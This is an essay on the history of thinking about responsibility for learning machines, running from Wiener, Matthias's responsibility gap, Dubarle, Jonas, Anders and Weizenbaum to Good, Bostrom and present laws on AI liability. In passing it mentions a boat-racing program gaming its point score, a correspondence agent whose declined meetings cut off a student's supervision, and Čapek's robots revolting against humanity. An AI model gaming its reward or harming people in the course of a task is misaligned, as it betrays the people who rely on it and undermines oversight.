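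Wiener also said that people used computers intelligently in only 10 percent of cases, and that many used them "to buy intelligence that isn't there". He answered "If we let them" when asked whether machines could declare war and doom mankind.

### Blame for what nobody foresaw

All this is hard to reconcile with Wiener's own account of learning machines. If even the maker of a checkers program cannot foresee its moves, it seems unfair to blame him for them, just as people don't usually blame a driver whose well-maintained brakes fail without warning.

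Wiener never answered this objection directly, but his texts support a reply. He wrote in 1954 that people should not let a machine that cannot learn decide their conduct unless they had "previously examined the laws of its action" and found its principles acceptable. A machine that can learn may change how it decides after they have examined it, so examining it gives them much less assurance. People can know this before they start the machine, so if they rely on it anyway, they are responsible for taking the risk, even though they could not have predicted what it would do. Wiener wrote that anyone who did not understand this and threw his responsibility on a machine, "whether it can learn or not", would find that responsibility "coming back seated on the whirlwind".

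Another of his examples of evasion is an old trick in stories of magic, in which a man vows to sacrifice the first living creature he sees after a safe return. In the Bible, for example, Jephthah promises God that if he wins a battle, he will sacrifice whatever first comes out of his house to meet him, and his daughter comes out. He did not foresee this, but he knew that he was leaving the choice of victim to chance.

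A hospital that uses a diagnostic program is in a similar position, though with a far better purpose. Suppose the program wrongly sends home 1 patient in 1,000, and the hospital uses it on 50,000 patients. The manager can predict that the program will fail about 50 patients, but not which ones. If doctors working alone would wrongly send home 200, she has a good reason to use the program. She is still responsible for the 50, in the sense that she owes them an explanation, but she has not necessarily done anything wrong.

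The manager can therefore have "full responsibility" without being guilty, but she can't dismiss a mistake by saying that the program made it. Wiener's word "continuing" suggests that her duty lasts after she installs the program. If the failures rise from 50 to 300, she has to notice and reconsider using it.

The reply is weaker when nobody could have imagined the kind of harm, let alone its victim. A program might work safely for ten years and then fail in a way that no test could have revealed. Wiener admired the Greeks' tragic view of life, in which, he wrote, punishment also falls on a man "whose sole crime is ignorance". That may be how the world treats people, but it doesn't show that they deserve the punishment.

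### The responsibility gap

Fifty years after Wiener's chapter, the German researcher Andreas Matthias came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), he argued that learning machines do things for which nobody can fairly be blamed. He did not cite Wiener.

Matthias started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives. With an ordinary product, the instructions pass control from the manufacturer to the user. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

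A learning machine upsets this arrangement. In one of his cases, an office tower's elevators keep adjusting to the flow of passengers. One leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The building's operators didn't set the elevator to do this. The manufacturer can say that the elevator had changed its own settings since delivery, so nobody at the factory could have predicted the delay.

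Better programming would not remove the problem, because such a machine learns by trial and error and so must make errors. The designer can at best show that it will do well on average in the long run. Matthias described programmers as gradually losing control, from writing every instruction to creating "software organisms" whose code they cannot check. People often cannot supervise the result either, because the machine is too fast or has better information than they do. Society must then either give up these machines, an option he called unrealistic, or accept that in some cases nobody is responsible.

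Matthias and Wiener agree about the facts but focus on different acts. Matthias asks who controlled the elevator when it failed to arrive, and nobody did. Wiener would ask who decided to rely on an elevator of that kind. In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning, but he calls this "a different point" and adds that there might not have been a safe alternative to sell.

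In another footnote he wrote that statistics are no use in deciding who is responsible, because knowing that 97 percent of elevators run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors. That is true for one late elevator, but the expected number of failures is among the most useful things to know when deciding whether to install the elevators, or the diagnostic program in the hospital.

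Matthias is more persuasive about small, reasonable risks. Nobody needs to feel guilty about one executive's missed meeting if the elevators save thousands of people time every day. He noted that society already spreads the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance.

### Replies to Matthias

Some later writers have also looked for an earlier choice to blame. Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, assigns primary responsibility to people who voluntarily did something that put the situation beyond control and expected to benefit from it. This is close to the view of Wiener, who also disliked people who profit from risks to others. Gong's claim that every apparent responsibility gap involves at least one such person seems doubtful, since a volunteer might give a diagnostic program to a poor clinic without expecting to benefit.

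The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the idea of a responsibility gap to autonomous weapons in 2006. He argued that as a weapon makes more of its own choices, its designers eventually stop being responsible for what it does. A writer on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics objected that there is no gap if people deploy a weapon knowing that it will commit war crimes. The writer found a gap most plausible when people don't know that the weapon could commit them, though Wiener would add that they should have tried to find out.

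"Responsibility" can also mean several things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divided the responsibility gap into four. There may be no one to blame for a decision, no one who can explain it, or no public official who has to account for it. In the fourth gap, the people who build and use a system don't recognize their duty to prevent harm. Matthias was writing about blame. Wiener's gadget worshipper creates the fourth gap on purpose.

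The philosopher Maximilian Kiener, in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, asks whether people could close a responsibility gap by declaring that they take responsibility. A company might well do so after an accident. But in Wiener's view, the people who relied on the machine are responsible whether or not they say so. Otherwise, a gadget worshipper could avoid responsibility by keeping quiet.

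Some writers think the gap does not need closing, and others think philosophers have not closed it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that a gap is not always a problem. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) still finds one when an AI agent commits a crime that neither its developer nor its user could predict. A gap is more plausible for crimes than for compensation, because many crimes require intent, while a company can owe money for harm it never meant to cause.

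### Designer, owner or operator

Wiener's answer has a practical weakness, because he rarely distinguished the people who design a machine from those who own or operate it. In the 1960 article, he wrote that automation removes understanding from the mind of "the designer and operator", as if they were one person (quoted in Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery*, 2017). In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he moved from engineers to their employers to the official at the button without saying how their duties differ.

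Suppose a hospital requires its doctors to follow a diagnostic program, and one of them obeys although she suspects it is wrong. Wiener would not excuse her because of the rule, or her manager because of the program. But holding everyone responsible doesn't settle who should have tested the program or who should compensate a harmed patient. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) leaves a similar question open about who is responsible for an AI agent's action: the owner, the user who triggered it or the organization that deployed the agent.

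California has since made part of Wiener's position law. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in a lawsuit that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the *California Tech Legislation Roundup* by EPIC, a privacy organization.

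The legislators acted even though the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no defendant who had used the excuse successfully. The analysis did describe an attempt in Canada. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to his grandmother's funeral, that he could claim a discount on the fare after he had flown. When he applied, the airline refused and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02. Air Canada may not have foreseen what the chatbot would tell Moffatt, but it had chosen to let a chatbot answer customers' questions.

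The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, feared that the bill would also exclude relevant evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final law lets defendants present evidence that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. So a developer can still make an argument like Matthias's in court. The law sets no rule for dividing responsibility among developers, modifiers and users, so courts have to do that case by case.

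In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), Baum, Kiener and colleagues divide the duties more clearly and, like Wiener, place the main one before the machine acts. The person an AI agent works for has to specify its purposes, its limits, the considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back. Afterward she has to inspect what it did and revise her instructions. The organization that deploys the agent has to appoint a competent overseer, and the provider has to supply a system that people can oversee. If nobody can make the system overseeable, it should not be deployed yet.

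Baum and colleagues give the example of the head of a research group whose agent handles her correspondence. In one case they imagine, the pattern of meetings it declines cuts a student off from supervision. They ask whether her instructions protected her students and whether she checked the results properly, not whether she foresaw any particular refusal. She owes the student an answer even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. Since having to explain oneself is not a punishment, this avoids much of the unfairness that worried Matthias.

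Checking is the difficult part. If the agent handles 40 messages an hour for ten hours, and she spends 30 seconds on each, reviewing them all would take three hours and twenty minutes a day, which is much of the time the agent was supposed to save. She therefore has to look for patterns and choose in advance which messages to see herself, and she may choose badly.

Both the California law and the proposal by Baum and colleagues assume that somebody can identify the people behind a machine. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats AI agents with no identifiable human owner as the hardest cases. Someone presumably started such an agent, and Wiener would hold that person responsible, but the agent's victims can't demand an explanation or compensation from someone they can't find.

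## What did critics from theology, philosophy and literature add?

Blaming people for relying on a machine makes sense only if they were free to do without it. In his review of *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* on December 28, 1948, the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle described a machine that almost no one would be free to do without. The philosophers Hans Jonas and Günther Anders and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum later raised other objections that an engineer could not meet just by giving a machine a better goal.

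### A machine that would govern

Dubarle wrote his article less than ten weeks after *Cybernetics* came out. Triclot notes in *La machine à gouverner* (2010) that there were almost no real computers in the world at the time, and none in France. Dubarle nevertheless thought the new calculating machines probably mattered more than the atomic bomb. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints the article in full.

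His governing machine would first collect data, for example on production and markets. It would combine them with the average psychology of the population and the measures a government could take at that moment, and work out what would probably happen. (Wiener's English translation renders these "measures" as measurable quantities, which loses the idea that the machine compares policies.) People's behavior can't be predicted with certainty, so the machine would have to use probabilities, as an anti-aircraft predictor does. Finally, it would treat politics as a game in von Neumann's sense and pick the best move, as a chess machine does.

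The state would then be the best-informed player in every field and the only one coordinating all the others. Everyone else would have to cooperate with the plan or face almost immediate ruin. A manufacturer who ignored the plan would go bankrupt without any police involvement.

Dubarle doubted that such a machine would work soon, because people change their behavior when they see the results of the game. He cited the American election of the month before, when the Gallup poll had wrongly predicted that President Truman would lose. He thought the forecasts could be stable only if most people were either sufficiently unaware of what was happening or willing to leave the decisions to one or a few privileged players. In the first case, skilled players could exploit them and even organize ways to keep them unaware.

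An invented example shows why. Suppose that 10,000 drivers choose between two roads, and a machine correctly works out that 7,000 will take road A tomorrow. If it publishes this forecast, many drivers will avoid road A. Suppose that 9,000 − x drivers take road A when the published forecast is x. Then only 2,000 take it after a forecast of 7,000. If the machine changes its forecast to 2,000, 7,000 take it, and the forecasts can keep alternating between the two numbers forever. The original forecast would have come true if the drivers had never heard it. The traffic would also be predictable if every driver took the road the machine assigned.

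But Dubarle missed another possibility. The machine could publish a forecast of 4,500, which would come true because 9,000 − 4,500 is 4,500. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is a public forecast that will still come true after people react to it, and Herbert Simon showed the same for election polls. A government could therefore have stable forecasts without keeping anyone ignorant or obedient. But to find them, it has to know how people will react, and Dubarle worried mainly that their reactions keep changing.

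He concluded that the century was wavering between endless turbulence and a political monster that made Hobbes's Leviathan look like a pleasant joke. Under such a power, deliberate injustice might become the only way to make the masses statistically happy, and the world would be "worse than hell" for anyone who saw it clearly. He suggested that the cybernetics teams recruit some serious anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher.

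Wiener called Dubarle's review very penetrating and quoted it at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He replied that the danger lay in the people who would use such a machine. This doesn't really contradict Dubarle, who had made the state the dominant player and had never suggested that the machine would seize power for itself. Wiener added, as a reason for hope, that the machine could not yet cope with the enormous variety of human situations and could dominate only a society in which individuals no longer differed. That protection is weaker if a government can collect data on each person separately, because it then doesn't need people to be alike.

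Wiener agreed that the anthropologists and the philosopher were needed. He wrote that scientists had to understand human nature, people's own purposes, and "why we wish to control" them.

Dubarle objected to how his imagined machine kept people predictable. He would have objected even if it did exactly what its owners wanted and produced excellent figures for happiness, so a more carefully worded goal would not have satisfied him. But he soon stopped treating the matter as urgent. According to Triclot, he wrote in the magazine *Esprit* in September 1950 that the means for scientific government had barely begun to exist and that there was plenty of time to think about it.

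Lewis Mumford, an American writer on cities and technology, thought people had built the first governing machine about five thousand years ago. In *The Myth of the Machine* (1967–1970) he called it the megamachine. It consisted of the laborers, overseers and scribes who built the pyramids, each doing a fixed task on orders from above. Wiener had complained that organizations use people as cogs. Mumford added that such organizations existed long before computers, which he saw as the latest equipment for an old kind of rule. His history is very sweeping, but it explains why replacing the computers might change little.

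### Serving a purpose and having one

Wiener's talk of goal-seeking machines went back to a 1943 paper about purpose that he wrote with Rosenblueth and Bigelow. Pickering describes its underlying idea as that of a system that acts to reduce the gap between the present state of affairs and an intended one. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who had studied with Martin Heidegger, asked whose intention this was.

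Richard Taylor had already complained in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that the paper's definition of purpose covered almost anything. In "A Critique of Cybernetics" (*Social Research*, 1953), Jonas argued that the definition would be wrong even if it covered only animals and guided missiles, because it confuses serving a purpose with having one.

Jonas thought that a homing torpedo, like a hammer, serves a purpose but does not have one. A hammer serves to drive nails, but the purpose is the carpenter's. The torpedo uses feedback from a sensor to steer its rudder toward the ship, but the purpose of sinking the ship belongs to the person aboard the submarine.

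A cat chasing a mouse also has senses and muscles connected by feedback. Jonas held that feedback can explain how the cat corrects its course, but not why it chases the mouse. The cat has a need, because a living body must keep replacing its own material to go on existing, so it matters to the cat whether it catches anything. A machine can sit idle and start again tomorrow, but an animal that stops replacing its material dies.

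If Jonas is right, "the purpose put into the machine" is only a figure of speech. Wiener's warning still holds, because a machine can serve a purpose other than its user's. In October 1944, for example, a torpedo with no purpose of its own turned around and sank the American submarine that had fired it, the *Tang*.

Jonas also gives some support to Wiener's view of responsibility, since a purpose that doesn't belong to the machine ought to belong to a person. Samuel made nearly the same claim in 1960 when he said that a machine's intentions were its programmer's. This is harder to maintain when the machine learns. The boat-racing program that circled a lagoon collecting points was not doing what its designers wanted, and it is not obvious whose purpose it served. Jonas can say that it served the designers' purpose badly, but someone predicting where the boat would go next would do better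 to assume that it was after points.

A defender of cybernetics can best answer that "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defined purpose by behavior, so it made no claim about whether anything matters to a torpedo. A captain trying to escape a torpedo should treat it as trying to hit him, whether or not hitting him matters to it. The defender can also offer to build a machine with the need Jonas found missing. Grey Walter's tortoises could return to a hutch to recharge when their batteries ran down, which looks a good deal like hunger. Jonas would presumably have replied that a tortoise with a flat battery isn't dead, because someone can recharge it next year. But tardigrades, microscopic animals that live in moss, can also dry out until they show almost no metabolism and revive years later when they get wet.

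So Jonas's distinction between living things and machines is less sharp than he thought, though he is still right that closing a gap is not the same as caring whether it closes. Wiener may have mostly agreed with him. Nemenyi observes in *Robot Makes Free* that Wiener consistently called machines "automatic" and avoided "autonomous", because somebody else has to prescribe their laws.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", imagines what might happen if artificial servants began to care what happened to them. Its robots are artificial people made of flesh, two and a half times as productive as humans, and at first they go indifferently to their own destruction. A few start gnashing their teeth, and the company sends them to the stamping mill. Later the robots revolt and exterminate mankind, and one of them justifies the killing by saying, "Read history." Nemenyi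 thinks Čapek's point is that the humans who serve profit and the state are robots too. When MIT students performed the play in May 1950, Wiener gave the prologue and described a future airplane factory with two dozen robots and one human expert to program them.

### More than people can imagine

Günther Anders, a friend of Jonas from their student days, was more concerned with the limits of people than with those of machines. In the first volume of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man", 1956), he argued that people can now make far more than they can imagine, and do far more than they can feel or answer for. He called this the Promethean gap, after the Titan who stole fire for mankind.

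Anders's main example was the hydrogen bomb. People can easily kill a hundred thousand others, he wrote, but nobody can mourn or repent of a hundred thousand deaths. A person can perhaps picture ten victims and grieve for one. Older moralists had warned against wicked desires, but Anders thought a man without any could help destroy a city, because he did not grasp what he was doing in a way that would affect him. He later called his contemporaries "inverted utopians" because they could not imagine what they were producing, whereas utopians cannot produce what they imagine.

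Some experimental evidence supports the part about feeling. In 2007 the psychologists Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people given five dollars donated an average of $2.38 to help a hungry girl whose name and photograph they saw, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave an average of $1.14.

Anders also noticed that people felt inferior to the things they made, and he called this feeling Promethean shame. In 1942 he visited a technology exhibition in California with a friend, who hid his hands behind his back in front of the machines. Anders thought his friend was ashamed of having been born instead of manufactured. Wiener's gadget worshipper despises other people for being unreliable, but Anders had in mind people who despised themselves for it too.

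This kind of shame would make it easier for people to hand over decisions to machines. Anders told a story about General Douglas MacArthur, who wanted measures in the Korean War that might have started a third world war. According to Anders, the authorities put the question to an "electric brain", which calculated that such a war would not be worth fighting. Anders thought that consulting the machine humiliated mankind, even though the answer was no. The story is probably a newspaper exaggeration, since President Truman and his advisers had ample reasons to overrule MacArthur. Still, it shows that Anders would have objected even to a machine that gave the right answer for the right reasons, if people consulted it because they no longer trusted their own judgment.

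Wiener feared that the scoring in war games would leave out what a country really wanted. If Anders is right, the officials who set the points for a lost city cannot grasp what they are scoring, so telling them to specify their purpose more carefully won't help much. Anders wanted people to practice stretching their imagination and feelings until these caught up with what they could do, but he said little about how to do this.

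He underestimated people's ability to act on numbers they can't picture, though. A public health official can't imagine 50,000 measles patients, but she can still order the vaccine. People build rules and institutions partly so that good decisions don't depend on how strongly anyone feels. His argument is stronger for something like nuclear war, where nobody has the experience needed to make good rules.

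### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum came to similar worries as a computer scientist. At MIT between 1964 and 1966, he wrote ELIZA, a program that carried on typed conversations in English. He named it after the flower seller in Bernard Shaw's *Pygmalion*, because people could teach it to speak better.

ELIZA works by matching patterns. It scans a sentence for words from a ranked list of keywords and picks the highest-ranked one. If someone types "It seems that you hate me", the program finds "you" and matches the sentence to a pattern of any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". It takes the words between "you" and "me", in this case "hate", and inserts them into a prepared reply: "What makes you think I hate you?" If a sentence contains no keyword, the program gives a neutral reply, such as "Please go on", or returns to an earlier remark containing "my", such as one about "my mother" or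 "my job".

ELIZA's lists and patterns sit in a separate script, and Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns a patient's statements into questions. He chose this role because such a therapist can seem to know almost nothing. If a patient says he went for a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says, "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users likewise supplied all the understanding in the conversation.

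People's reactions to his program shocked Weizenbaum. A slide from the University of St Andrews lecture *Joseph Weizenbaum* lists three: people wanted private conversations with the program, therapists suggested automated therapy, and some people believed it had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. The Stanford psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues, who had developed a similar program, wrote in 1966 that a computer system might handle several hundred patients an hour.

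Weizenbaum concluded that a short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The secretary's request is poor evidence for that. She may only have minded her employer reading over her shoulder, just as people keep diaries private without believing that the paper understands them. The case does show that people will confide in something they know to be a program, and they still do. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* reports that OpenAI's head of safety described having a "quite emotional, personal conversation" with ChatGPT's voice mode, a few days after its release.

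### What computers ought not to do

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that people should not give some tasks to computers, even if computers can do them. He wrote that he could see no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer might in principle attain. But he argued that a computer would learn about the world differently from a person, who has a body, a childhood and the prospect of death, so its intelligence would remain alien in some human affairs.

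Weizenbaum called one group of projects obscene, meaning that the mere idea of them should disgust a civilized person. They included connecting an animal's brain to a computer, and using a computer in any role that requires respect, understanding and love between people. His main example of such a role was psychotherapy, and another was judging. John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, had once asked him what judges know that people cannot tell a computer. McCarthy's own answer was "Nothing", but Weizenbaum thought it was monstrous even to ask the question.

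He objected less strongly to projects that meet no pressing need and could have irreversible side effects nobody can fully foresee. He wanted people to approach these projects, including automatic speech recognition, with the utmost caution.

Weizenbaum's chapter on programs that nobody understands makes an argument that doesn't depend on disgust. Wiener had worried about machines that learn, but Weizenbaum pointed out that programs can become incomprehensible without learning anything. A team writes a large program, other people patch it for years, the first team leaves, and in the end nobody knows what rules it follows to reach its decisions. People are also afraid to change it, because by then they depend on it and any substantial change might stop it from working.

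His example of where this leads was the secret American bombing of Cambodia. Officials had arranged for the Pentagon's computers to turn true reports into false ones, and government leaders with access to the secret printouts believed them. When this came out in 1973, Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, regretted that they had become "slaves to these damned computers". The computers had worked as programmed, so this is a better example of Wiener's gadget worship than of a program nobody understood.

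### McCarthy's review

In his review, "An Unreasonable Book", McCarthy called the book moralistic and incoherent. He said it used computer science to support the view of Mumford and others that science had given people an immoral picture of the world. He wrote that moralizing that is both vehement and vague "invites authoritarian abuse", and he feared that officials or activists could apply the word "obscene", which the book never defined, to any research they disliked.

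He saw nothing immoral in a computer psychotherapist if it cured people. He slightly qualified his answer about judges, saying he would stand by it if the question was what people could *eventually* tell a computer, especially if it concerned only what one person can reliably teach another.

Weizenbaum (1976) answered a draft of McCarthy's review on April 16 in *A Response to John McCarthy*. He was angry that McCarthy had traced the book to "new left" politics and a fight over appointments at MIT, and called such tactics indecent. He denied having said that computers could not reason as powerfully as people, or that research should stop if it hadn't succeeded in twenty years, and cited pages where he had written the opposite. He said his main point was that no single way of seeing the world is enough, whether it comes from computing, science, religion or politics.

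Weizenbaum compared computer therapy to lobotomy, which also "cured" certain disorders. A surgeon has to regard the patient as an object while operating, but patients should never have to see themselves that way. Weizenbaum feared that treatment by a computer would necessarily teach patients to see themselves as objects.

McCarthy (1976) responded two days later with *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, in which he conceded a fair amount. He would drop the remark about the new left unless he could put it better. He had been wrong to call science the main source of knowledge, since nobody uses it to find out who his father is. He knew of no computer therapist that he would support, and thought work on one premature. But he did not change his position on the principle. He said that lobotomy was no cure because it destroyed essential parts of the personality, and that a program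 should have to pass medicine's customary tests of efficacy and side effects. He also asked how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not committing an obscenity.

Weizenbaum had not given a definition in his reply of April 16, and this is the weakest point in his case. He said he wanted dangerous views discussed, not suppressed, but someone who calls a colleague's research obscene should not be surprised if others try to stop it. McCarthy mentioned that activists were already proposing this.

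McCarthy was also right that the book is incoherent. The quotations Weizenbaum offered in his defense didn't impress McCarthy, who thought the book regularly paired an extreme statement with its opposite. Sarasin (2022), who had no stake in the quarrel, finds the book sweeping, contradictory and even backward-looking. Not everyone in the field was as hostile as McCarthy. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) thought that his fellow computer scientists could benefit from the challenge "to sharpen our moral criteria".

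McCarthy answered the claim that computers must remain alien by pointing to people who are deaf and blind and still develop a view of the world much like everyone else's. Their example shows that a mind can do without much of the usual information. It is weaker evidence that a mind can do without a body, since deaf-blind people also get hungry, have mothers and expect to die. Today's language models have none of these experiences but discuss grief and embarrassment sensibly, so they have evidently learned a great deal about human affairs from text alone. That doesn't settle whether they understand what they discuss, which is what Weizenbaum and McCarthy were arguing about.

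Both men's positions have held up fairly well. In 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College reported a randomized trial in which people with depression who used a therapy chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list. McCarthy had asked for this kind of test, but it doesn't address Weizenbaum's fear that machine therapy would change what everyone thinks a person is. No trial on a few hundred patients could measure that change.

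Weizenbaum predicted that governments would use speech recognition for snooping, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden later showed that the US National Security Agency was using it to search recorded calls. But he was wrong to think speech recognition met no pressing need, since deaf people now use it to read captions of live conversations on their phones.

### Wrong assumptions or the wrong job

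McCarthy argued more generally in his reply that if someone puts wrong assumptions into a computer program and gets wrong answers, the fault lies in the assumptions, not in rationality. Most engineers would probably agree. His examples were the Defense Department and Donella Meadows, whose team had used a computer model to forecast limits to economic growth. Wiener's advice to be sure of the purpose put into the machine makes partly the same point, though he also wanted people to keep the power to intervene.

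According to the University of St Andrews' summary, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum told of some scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but did not feel that a moral objection was enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. McCarthy could reply that their goal left out the people who would step on the mines, and that counting them would have changed the result. Weizenbaum objected that the scientists had felt unable to oppose the bombing without a calculation.

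An engineer can accommodate some of Weizenbaum's other objections in the same way. If a patient wants another person to understand her, a program that makes her feel better has not met her goal, and a correct statement of the goal would rule the program out. Weizenbaum and McCarthy could then agree about that patient, but they would still disagree about one who only wanted to feel better and was content with the machine, because Weizenbaum thought the harm extended beyond her.

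McCarthy's remedy also has a practical difficulty. He acknowledged that a wrong assumption might be built into the program itself, which he thought worse than wrong data. Somebody has to find that assumption before correcting it, and after many people have patched a program over twenty years, there may be nobody left who can find it.

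## How did these warnings reach present-day discussion of AI risk?

In his chapter on programs that nobody understands, Weizenbaum quoted Wiener's 1960 article and wrote that the possibility Wiener had described had long since become reality. Few other computer scientists of the 1970s paid the article much attention. By the 2020s, researchers were quoting it on the opening pages of introductions to AI alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what people intend or value.

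The evidence that these warnings were passed from one generation to the next varies from writer to writer. Sometimes a later author says that an early text changed his mind. More often he only cites it, which proves that he knew the text when he wrote but not that he got the idea there, since scholars often find their predecessors after they have done their thinking. Sometimes the ideas only resemble each other, which is weak evidence because two people can draw on the same fairy tale or run into the same problem.

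### From Good to Bostrom

Good's influence on later readers is the best documented. Around 2010 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran a popular blog about atheism, came across Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion on the discussion site LessWrong. He wrote in *My Own Story*, a chapter of *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, that it "ran me over like a train" because it followed from things he already believed. He spent a week looking for counterarguments, then put his other projects on hold, quit his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley, where he became executive director of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with superintelligent machines.

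Muehlhauser found Good's paragraph on LessWrong, a site that grew around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who had helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000. Yudkowsky's early reading included Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist. *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), an online message he wrote at 18, begins with Vinge recalling that he had wanted interstellar empires and found that unbridled optimism had consequences he could not escape.

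Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterward. He quoted Good's paragraph and wrote that Good had captured "the essence of the runaway" without pursuing its most disturbing consequences. He argued that such a machine would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He also paraphrased Good's later "Meta-Golden Rule" as treating your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He liked the rule, but most of his friends did not believe in it.

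Vinge may have reached the idea through his novels and cited Good as a predecessor, since he did not say that Good gave it to him. He had already written about it for the magazine *Omni* in 1983, and he thought science fiction writers had perhaps been the first to feel its effects. When they tried to work out what technology would do, they found "an opaque wall across the future" where they had once set their stories of galactic empires. Vinge also cited von Neumann as a predecessor. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled a conversation in which von Neumann spoke of progress approaching an "essential singularity", but Vinge remarked that von Neumann still seemed to mean ordinary progress, not superhuman minds.

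Within a decade Yudkowsky was tracing his view to a different predecessor, Good. Yudkowsky (2007) divided believers in a technological singularity into three schools and named Good and himself as the two advocates of the "Intelligence Explosion" school. He argued that the strong form of its position contradicted the strong form of Vinge's, which held that nobody can predict anything beyond the arrival of smarter minds. He later opened *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) with Good's paragraph and spent the paper on a question Good had not addressed, how much further improvement each improvement would make possible.

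The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a much larger public with *Superintelligence* (2014). He quoted Good's paragraph in the first chapter and put Wiener's sentence about purposes in an endnote, as an exception to the pioneers' general lack of worry. This group of writers generally ranked Good above Wiener. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, named Turing, Good, von Neumann, Minsky and Vinge in their list of earlier discussions of the intelligence explosion, but not Wiener.

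From 1993 onward, people who worried about superintelligence were reading Good, and at least one of them changed careers because of it. In a 1970 paper, Good had also called for an association to study the dangers of superintelligent machines. The founders of the Singularity Institute set up a very similar organization thirty years later, but there is no sign that they knew of his proposal. Muehlhauser and Salamon seem to have been the first to cite the 1970 paper for what it said about superintelligence.

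Even Good's famous paragraph was not always quoted in full. In the book excerpt that Gizmodo published, Barrat complained that people almost always leave out Good's opening sentence about human survival and his closing condition that the machine be docile. Vinge and Bostrom kept the condition. Muehlhauser ended the sentence before the condition, which turns it into an unconditional prediction.

### Why AI researchers stopped reading Wiener

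Wiener had no such line of readers in artificial intelligence, partly because McCarthy, one of the field's founders, had set out to avoid him. McCarthy introduced the name "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Decades later he explained that he had wanted to escape association with cybernetics. He thought its concentration on analog feedback was a mistake, and he did not want to have to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

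The two groups did work differently. Ashby and Grey Walter had built devices that adjusted themselves continuously to their surroundings, while McCarthy and his colleagues wrote programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. Wiener also weakened his own side in 1952 by abruptly breaking off relations with McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts, who had together published the first mathematical model of a network of nerve cells in 1943.

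Military funding widened the split. In 1963 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency began funding Project MAC at MIT, which included Marvin Minsky's artificial intelligence group. Wiener had refused military money since the 1940s, so the students trained on these grants learned the subject from people who had accepted it.

Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky, told the story in 1988 as a fairy tale. In it, cybernetics had two daughters, a natural one who modeled her work on the brain and an artificial one who used computers. The artificial sister grew jealous and wanted all the research funds of "Lord DARPA" (the agency's later name). Papert himself had proved with Minsky, in *Perceptrons* (1969), that simple networks of Rosenblatt's kind could not do some tasks that seem easy, such as telling whether a drawn figure is all in one piece. Funding for neural networks then fell, though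 historians disagree about how much the book contributed.

Papert's 1968 memorandum against the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gives an idea of Wiener's standing four years after his death. Dreyfus had accused Wiener of boasting that chess machines could follow the textbooks into the middle game. In a section ironically headed "Norbert Wiener Exaggerates", Papert pointed out that Wiener had warned in his next sentence that such machines would also "commit absurdities". But Papert added that the incident had no importance, since Wiener "is not a leader in programmed Artificial Intelligence". In a note he grouped Wiener with Ashby, as someone who had contributed to the foundations of cybernetics but not directly to work with computers.

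This draft was about chess and contains nothing about Wiener's warnings. Samuel had replied to them in *Science* in 1960, but few other AI researchers did. The draft suggests that this was because the next generation did not consider Wiener a colleague whose objections they had to answer.

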